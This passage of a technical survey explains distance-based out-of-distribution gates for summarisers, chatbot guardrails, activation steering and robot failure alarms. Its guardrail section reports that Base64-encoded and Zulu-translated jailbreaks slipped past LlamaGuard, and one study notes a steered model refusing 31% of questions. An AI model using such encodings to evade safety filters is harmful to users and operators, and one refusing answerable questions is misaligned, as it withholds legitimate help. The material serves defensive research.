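Stopping is not always safe. A warehouse robot can usually stand still while it waits for help, but a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger. Where stopping is dangerous, the gate has to switch behaviour early enough for a safe manoeuvre, so an early alarm that is somewhat less reliable is more useful than a late but accurate one.

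### Shared blind spots

Monitors usually work with the features of the network they monitor, as Guérin and colleagues note. This saves computation, but it means that the classifier and its gate can fail on the same input. When dogs landed among the cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues, the gate needed the same feature to flag a dog that the classifier needed to distinguish it from a cat.

A test can make a gate look more reliable than it is. Suppose a gate catches 80% of errors in a test, and the classifier then makes 500 errors in use. If 100 of them arise because the embedding lacks a relevant feature, those inputs look like ordinary in-distribution inputs, and the gate flags only about 5% of them. If it still catches 80% of the other 400, it catches about 325 errors in total instead of the 400 expected from the test. The classifier's confidence may not reveal the roughly 95 errors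 missed in the first group either.

A separate embedding, like the one in Kazanskii and Kasianov's gate, can separate some inputs that the first network's embedding does not. This works best if the second network was trained on different data or for a different task. Training a second classifier on the same classes would not require it to tell dogs from cats either.

Using a separate embedding has a drawback besides the extra computation. Whether an input is OMS depends on the classifier, and an independent embedding carries no information about where that classifier is weak. An image may be close to a centroid in the separate embedding and still lie near the classifier's decision boundary. Combining the distance with the classifier's softmax confidence covers both unfamiliar images and those near the boundary, at least where the confidence is informative.

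A backup model built from the same pretrained network as the main classifier may repeat its mistakes. Even if the gate flags a dog as out-of-distribution, the backup may also label it a cat.

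## Distance gates in language models and robots

A gate on an image classifier scores one embedding to decide whether to accept one answer. A language model computes a vector for every token, and a robot controller computes one for every planned movement, so a gate has to turn many vectors into one decision. The fallbacks also vary more, and include withholding a text, updating a safety filter, leaving a model unmodified or stopping a robot arm.

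### Withholding a summary or translation

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, studied models that summarise or translate a text. Their summariser had learned from BBC news articles. When it received articles from CNN, it often produced "All images are copyrighted" as the summary. They proposed selective generation, in which the system shows a text only if a score suggests that it is good enough. The score works as follows:

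1. Average the network's last-layer vectors over the input tokens to get an input embedding, and over the output tokens to get an output embedding.
2. Fit one Gaussian to the input embeddings of the training examples and another to the embeddings of their reference outputs.
3. Fit a background Gaussian to each kind of embedding on general web text.
4. For a new text, subtract the squared Mahalanobis distance to the background from the squared distance to the training data.

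This is the relative Mahalanobis distance with web text in place of the pooled classes. Web pages have no reference summaries, so the background for the outputs uses summaries that the model generates from the pages. Those summaries also contain the flaws typical of the model's output on unfamiliar text, which makes them easier to distinguish from good summaries.

The table gives AUROCs in percent for the summariser, with BBC articles as the in-distribution data. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own output, averaged over the tokens.

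| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 42.4 | 90.9 | 85.1 |
| Input, plain distance | 65.1 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Input, relative distance | 82.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Output, plain distance | 94.4 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Output, relative distance | 95.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

Every distance easily detects Reddit stories and chats as out-of-distribution. On news from other publishers, the choice of embedding matters more than the choice of distance, since even the plain distance on output embeddings beats the relative distance on input embeddings. Ren and colleagues suggest that bad summaries, which may repeat themselves or miss the subject, look very different from the reference summaries. For translation, input embeddings work slightly better.

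A summary of an OOD article, such as one from CNN, may be perfectly good, so detecting OOD articles is not enough to identify poor summaries. The researchers asked crowd workers to rate 400 summaries from 1 to 5, with 100 each from the BBC, CNN/Daily Mail, Reddit and chat datasets. They compared each score with the ratings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. To combine perplexity and distance, they replaced each score with its percentile among all the texts and added the two percentiles.

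| Score | BBC articles only | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Output, relative distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

The distance is almost no help in telling good BBC summaries from bad ones. It helps by ranking the datasets, and three quarters of the rated summaries were of OOD texts. In a service that rarely receives such texts, perplexity alone would do about as well as perplexity combined with the distance.

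They also simulated the gate by withholding a growing share of the texts and measuring the average quality of the rest. The combined score gave the best quality at almost every withholding rate. It removed Reddit stories and chats first, and removed almost none of the BBC and CNN summaries until it had withheld 30% of all texts. For translation, distance alone did better than perplexity only when the system withheld more than about 65% of the texts, which few users would tolerate. They did not measure what users lose when the system withholds a text.

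Ren and colleagues ran their 2022 experiments on encoder–decoder models, which process the whole input in one part of the network and write the output with another. They expected the method to carry over to decoder-only models, the design behind most current chatbots. But when Agnimo and colleagues tried a similar method on such models in 2026, combining the distance with perplexity worked no better than perplexity alone. The two results are compatible, because the 2026 inputs came from the same tasks as the training data, and the distance had hardly helped on such inputs in 2022 either. More recent systems use distances for other decisions, such as which prompts a safety filter should learn from.

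### Scores that point the wrong way

An AUROC of 42.4% means that, by perplexity, summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles usually looked more familiar than those of BBC articles. The same happened in translation, where perplexity had an AUROC of 34.3% on computing texts and 36.3% on medical texts. A likely reason is that a model can assign high probability to stock phrases. A copyright notice, for example, is highly predictable after its first word, whatever the article says.

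Distances can also rank texts in the wrong order. On legal texts, the relative distance for outputs had an AUROC of 35.5%, so a legal sentence usually scored as more familiar than an ordinary test sentence. This may be because the legal texts shared 48.8% of their distinct words with the training data, more than any other test set. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on legal texts to 64.5% but lower it on the Koran from 93.9% to 6.1%.

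The reversed ranking on legal texts did not harm the gate, because the model translated those texts well. Accepting them was correct for a gate meant to protect quality, even though the benchmark counts it as a failure to detect OOD inputs. The stock phrase is dangerous because its score is low even though the output is bad.

### What an average over tokens hides

Averaging a text's token vectors can hide a fault in a single token. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and the token vectors of ordinary texts vary independently along some direction with a standard deviation of 1. The average then has a standard deviation of 0.1. If one token is off by 5, the average moves by 0.05, only half its standard deviation. The fault is easy to spot in the token's own vector, because the largest of 100 ordinary deviations in that direction is about 2.5. Averaging can also completely cancel two faults in opposite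 directions.

The largest token score has the opposite weakness. If all 100 token scores rise by 0.5 standard deviations, the average rises by five of its own standard deviations, while the largest deviation rises only from about 2.5 to 3.0. Averaging is therefore better for detecting changes that affect a whole text, such as a new language or format, and the maximum is better for detecting a single anomalous token.

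Averages over tokens vary more in short texts, so a detector whose covariance was estimated from long texts would give ordinary short texts much larger distances. Tokens in real texts are not independent, so averaging removes less noise than it does here, but short texts would still get larger distances.

### A guard that learns from its alarms

A guardrail is a separate model that checks prompts before they reach a chatbot. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built one after working with a toll-road company whose customer assistant runs on a language model. They wanted to catch jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past safety measures. LlamaGuard-8B, a well-known guardrail, blocked 72% of 100 harmful requests in plain English but only 12% of the same requests in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

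AdaptiveGuard is a small language model, GPT-2, fine-tuned to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Alongside the label, it computes a distance score:

1. Average the token vectors of the prompt in the second-to-last layer.
2. Measure the Mahalanobis distance to the centroid of the safe training prompts and to that of the unsafe ones, with a tied covariance, and keep the smaller distance.
3. Flag the prompt as OOD if the distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the training distances.
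4. Train the guard on the flagged prompt by adjusting a small set of added weights, so that it will recognise similar prompts as unsafe.

A harmful request in plain English lies near the unsafe centroid, so the guard blocks it without flagging it as unfamiliar. Flagging a prompt triggers an update but doesn't block the prompt, so the first prompt of a new attack can still get through if the classifier labels it safe.

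The test set contained 1,050 jailbreak prompts from ten kinds of attack and 954 plain prompts. Yang and colleagues report that 96.8% of the flagged prompts were jailbreaks and that the detector caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, though they also give the number caught as 992, which would be 94.5%. These figures imply about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the plain prompts. A cut-off at the 99th percentile should flag about 1% of plain prompts, but this one was set using the training prompts instead of held-out ones.

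The network had some preparation for the "unseen" jailbreaks, because its training included 17,176 jailbreak prompts from another collection and taught it to separate such prompts from ordinary ones. A more serious problem is that every OOD prompt in the test was an attack, so the test did not measure how the guard treats harmless OOD prompts. One of the ten attacks translates the request into Zulu, and the guard's training prompts all had fewer than 100 characters. A customer who writes in Zulu or pastes in a long invoice might therefore look as unfamiliar as an attacker.

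Such customers matter because the guard is trained on the prompts it flags. If 1% of 10,000 prompts are jailbreaks, the reported rates give about 95 correct flags and 345 false ones, so nearly four out of five updates would come from ordinary prompts. If the system labelled every flagged prompt unsafe, it would gradually learn to block customers, so a person should check the flagged prompts before training.

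The updates worked quickly when they used only attacks. For each kind of attack, Yang and colleagues set aside 50 detected prompts for testing and trained the guard on the others one at a time. AdaptiveGuard reached its best result after a median of 2 updates, compared with 4 for LlamaGuard trained the same way. The slowest attack took 38 updates, and Base64 and Zulu were among the hardest. Afterwards, the guard's F1 score on plain prompts was 85%, compared with 80% for LlamaGuard-8B. The detector had caught all the training and test prompts, so these results don't cover the jailbreaks it missed.

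In another test, one guard trained on all ten attacks in turn and ended up blocking every test prompt. But it was tested on each attack just after training on it, so the result doesn't show whether it still recognised earlier attacks. All these tests score only the guard's labels and don't measure how many harmful answers a chatbot behind the guard would have given.

### Steering only when a condition holds

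Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it. As the model generates text, the method replaces the vector $h$ that a layer computes for a token with another vector $h'$, often by adding a fixed direction. A direction towards truthfulness, for example, might be the average vector for true answers minus the average vector for false ones.

Steering a language model on every prompt can greatly reduce its accuracy on tasks the steering was not fitted for. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) fitted several steering methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and then tested the steered models on school maths problems. One method, SphericalSteer, reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on these problems from 48.7% to 1.0%. A gate can prevent this by steering only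 some inputs and using the unmodified model for the rest.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) describes conditional activation steering (CAST), which steers a model only if the cosine similarity between its internal vector and a stored contrast vector is high enough. Because the threshold is hard, a cutoff of 0.30 would mean no steering at a similarity of 0.29 and full steering at 0.31.

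Their own method, DSAS, adjusts the steering strength for each token. At each layer, a logistic regression estimates the probability that the token's vector comes from unwanted text, and this probability sets the strength. CAA instead adds one fixed direction to every input. The next table shows the toxicity, in percent, of the models' replies to prompts designed to provoke toxic text. The researchers tuned every method so that general knowledge, measured by the MMLU benchmark, fell by at most 3% and perplexity on Wikipedia rose by at most 5%.

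| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| CAST | 11.46 | 14.07 | 11.13 |
| CAA on every input | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| CAA scaled by DSAS | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |

CAST did better than steering everything on both Qwen models and much worse on Gemma. DSAS did best on all three models, in a comparison run by its inventors. The two gates differ in more than how sharply they switch, so the table does not show that a gradual gate beats a hard one. The comparison does test the whole system's behaviour, including what the gate is supposed to protect.

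Neither gate measures distance from known examples. The logistic regression in DSAS divides the space into two sides. As in the airplane example, a vector far from all the training text can therefore lie deep on the "unwanted" side and receive full steering.

### A nearest-neighbour gate for steering

Dalili and colleagues propose a gate that does measure distance and works with any steering method. To fit it for truthfulness, they collect internal vectors for questions paired with false answers and scale them to length 1. The gate then works in four steps:

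1. For each stored vector, find the angle to its 32nd nearest neighbour among the others.
2. Take the 98th percentile of these angles as the reference distance $\rho_{\text{ref}}$.
3. For a new prompt, take the vector at the last token and find the angle $\rho$ to its 32nd nearest stored vector.
4. Compute the gate value $g$ and use it for every token of the reply.

The gate value and the new vector are

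$$g = \frac{1}{1+(\rho/\rho_{\text{ref}})^{\gamma}}, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + g\,(h'-h)$$

The steering applies in full when $g = 1$ and leaves the vector unchanged when $g = 0$. At the reference distance, half of the steering applies. Dalili and colleagues set $\gamma = 200$, which in practice makes the gate nearly as abrupt as CAST's threshold. A prompt 1% closer than the reference distance gets 88% of the steering, and one 1% farther away gets 12%. At 2% closer or farther, the figures are 98% and 2%.

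They tested the gate with four steering methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The first column of figures gives the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative, and all figures are percentages. COBRAS is the steering method the paper introduces.

| Method | TruthfulQA | Maths problems | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 |
| CAA | 61.0 | 15.8 | 59.8 |
| CAA with gate | 58.6 | 48.9 | 61.6 |
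| ODESteer | 62.5 | 20.4 | 60.4 |
| ODESteer with gate | 58.2 | 49.5 | 61.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5 | 1.0 | 45.5 |
| SphericalSteer with gate | 61.7 | 47.3 | 61.6 |
| COBRAS | 68.1 | 1.3 | 48.5 |
| COBRAS with gate | 63.6 | 47.7 | 61.6 |

With the gate, all four interventions kept most of their gain in truthfulness, and the model kept almost all of its other abilities. This is strong evidence for distance gating because it comes from the gated model's behavior and because the same gate worked with four different interventions.

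However, a percentile setting that one model needs can remove most of the benefit of steering on another. When Dalili and colleagues raised the percentile from 98 to 99.5 for COBRAS on Llama, accuracy on the maths problems fell from 47.5% to 11.6%. On Mistral 7B, the 98th percentile blocked most of the steering, and the TruthfulQA score was 42.7%, compared with 36.9% for the unsteered model. At the 99.5th percentile, the score reached 59.5% with no loss in maths.

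They traced the problem on Llama to the calibration data. The reference distances come from vectors for questions with answers, but the gate scores a prompt before there is any answer. Even a typical TruthfulQA prompt therefore lies farther away than 96% of the reference examples, and a typical maths prompt farther than 99.2%. Any useful threshold has to fall in the narrow range between these two percentiles. A conformal guarantee would not hold, because the prompts and the reference examples are not exchangeable.

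Their second gate avoids the mismatch. It scores how close a prompt is to both the desired and the undesired examples, and ranks this score among those of ordinary TruthfulQA prompts. If a share $r$ of those prompts looks more familiar than the new one, the gate value is

$$g = \min\left(1,\ \frac{1-r}{1-p}\right)$$

With $p = 0.8$, a prompt at the 80th percentile gets full steering, one at the 90th gets half, and one beyond all the reference prompts gets none. This gate gave COBRAS slightly better results, with 64.8% on TruthfulQA and 48.6% in maths. It was also less sensitive to its setting. Raising $p$ from 0.6 to 0.9 lowered maths accuracy gradually, from 49.7% to 43.6%.

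The maths and MMLU prompts are fairly easy for the gate to recognise because each begins with five solved examples, a format the TruthfulQA prompts do not share. Two sets of general-knowledge questions used the same instruction as TruthfulQA and were harder for the gate. With $p = 0.7$ on Llama, prompts from one of these sets, Natural Questions, still received half of the steering on average, while maths prompts received 7%. Accuracy fell slightly at this setting, from 67.1% to 65.6%, but fell by almost seven points at $p = 0.9$. Part of the gate's success therefore depends on the prompt's layout rather than its subject.

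Whether the unsteered model is a good fallback depends on the purpose of the steering. If steering is an optional improvement, leaving unfamiliar prompts unsteered is cautious. But if it is meant to stop dangerous replies, the gate removes that protection from unfamiliar prompts, including new kinds of attack. Weighing the harm of each kind of mistake would then favour steering when in doubt, even if that makes some harmless answers worse.

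### Clusters that choose the direction

Clusters can also determine how to steer. In *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), every input gets steered, but inputs in different regions get different directions. The method works separately in each of the selected attention heads, which are parallel parts of a layer:

1. Use k-means to divide the vectors for desired behaviour into two to six clusters, and those for undesired behaviour into the same number.
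2. Pair each undesired cluster with a desired one, so that the directions from one to the other are as similar as possible across the pairs.
3. For a new token, find the nearest centroid and steer along the direction of its pair.

A variant picks the direction best aligned with the token's own vector, to disturb the token's meaning less. Both versions use the geometry to choose among directions, and neither has a threshold beyond which it stops steering. An input far from every cluster still gets the direction of the nearest one.

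Wang and colleagues found that, over six models, the variant raised the share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA by an average of 34.2% relative to the unsteered models, compared with 28.5% for the nearest-centroid version and 17.4% for SEA, the best earlier method. Much of the lead comes from one small model, Gemma 2 2B, whose score doubled from 0.279 to 0.572. On the other five models, the variant gained about 20% and SEA about 21%.

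The clusters did help to avoid a common side effect, in which a model becomes more "truthful" by declining to answer. Llama 2 7B refused 31% of the questions with a single steering direction and 8% with the variant of IDEEA. As with detection, the best-separated clusters were not the most useful. Choosing the number of clusters automatically, by how well they separated, gave worse results on all six models than using the same number on both sides.

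Choosing a steering direction and deciding whether to steer are separate problems, so the two approaches could be combined. The formula $h + g\,(h'-h)$ works with any $h'$, including one from IDEEA, but this combination still needs to be tested.

### Robots that plan several moves ahead

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. It plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses a distance to warn that the robot is about to fail at its task, so that a person or a safe fallback can take over. The method needs no recordings of failures, which are slow and sometimes dangerous to collect.

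The network computes one vector for each planned movement. For each position in the plan, the detector stores a mean and a covariance from the training data, with a small constant added to the diagonal. It then computes the squared Mahalanobis distance at every position and keeps the largest:

$$D = \max_{s}\ \big(f_s-\mu_s\big)^{\top}\big(\Sigma_s+\lambda I\big)^{-1}\big(f_s-\mu_s\big)$$

Here $f_s$ is the vector at position $s$. A single strange movement is enough to raise the score, whereas an average over the plan could hide it.

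These models produce movements by refining random noise, so the same camera image gives different vectors each time. Seligmann and colleagues draw one noise sample and use it for all the training data and new images, so that differences in the score come from what the robot sees.

Distance doesn't always predict failure, since a robot may fail in a familiar scene or succeed in an unfamiliar one. The second part of VLA-FAIL checks whether successive plans are consistent. Each new plan overlaps with the unused end of the previous one, and large disagreements between them suggest that the robot is switching between courses of action. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either the distance score or the consistency score crosses its threshold, which Seligmann and colleagues set by a conformal method on calibration data.

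The experiments tested two models on six real tasks, such as stacking and opening drawers, with about 80 attempts per task. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve for seven combinations of task and model. A perfect score is 1, and random alarms score about the share of attempts that fail, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task and model | Distance | Consistency | Either |
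|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, X-VLA | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Cups, X-VLA | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen, X-VLA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Distance did better on the drawers, and consistency did better on the blocks and cups. The combination usually scored between them, so its main benefit is that nobody has to know in advance which score suits the task. Across these seven rows, consistency alone did about as well as the combination on average (0.84 against 0.83). Both scores take very little computation, while the rival methods tested drew 32 samples and were too slow to run on a moving robot.

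Distance also responds faster than the consistency score. Plans sometimes change for good reasons, so the consistency score is a running average that gives the newest disagreement a weight of only 10%. If the disagreement jumps, the average takes seven rounds of planning to get halfway to the new level. The distance needs no smoothing, so it can trigger an alarm at once.

Early alarms are more useful, but precision and recall count a warning as fully correct even if it comes just before the cup hits the floor, so Seligmann and colleagues also report a measure that includes the time of detection. For the drawers with π0.5, distance scored 0.45 and consistency 0.53 on this measure, where lower is better.

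All these figures measure how well the alarms perform, not the effect of acting on them. To evaluate the whole system, a developer would have to let the alarm stop the robot or call a person, then count how many attempts this saves and how many it interrupts that would have succeeded.
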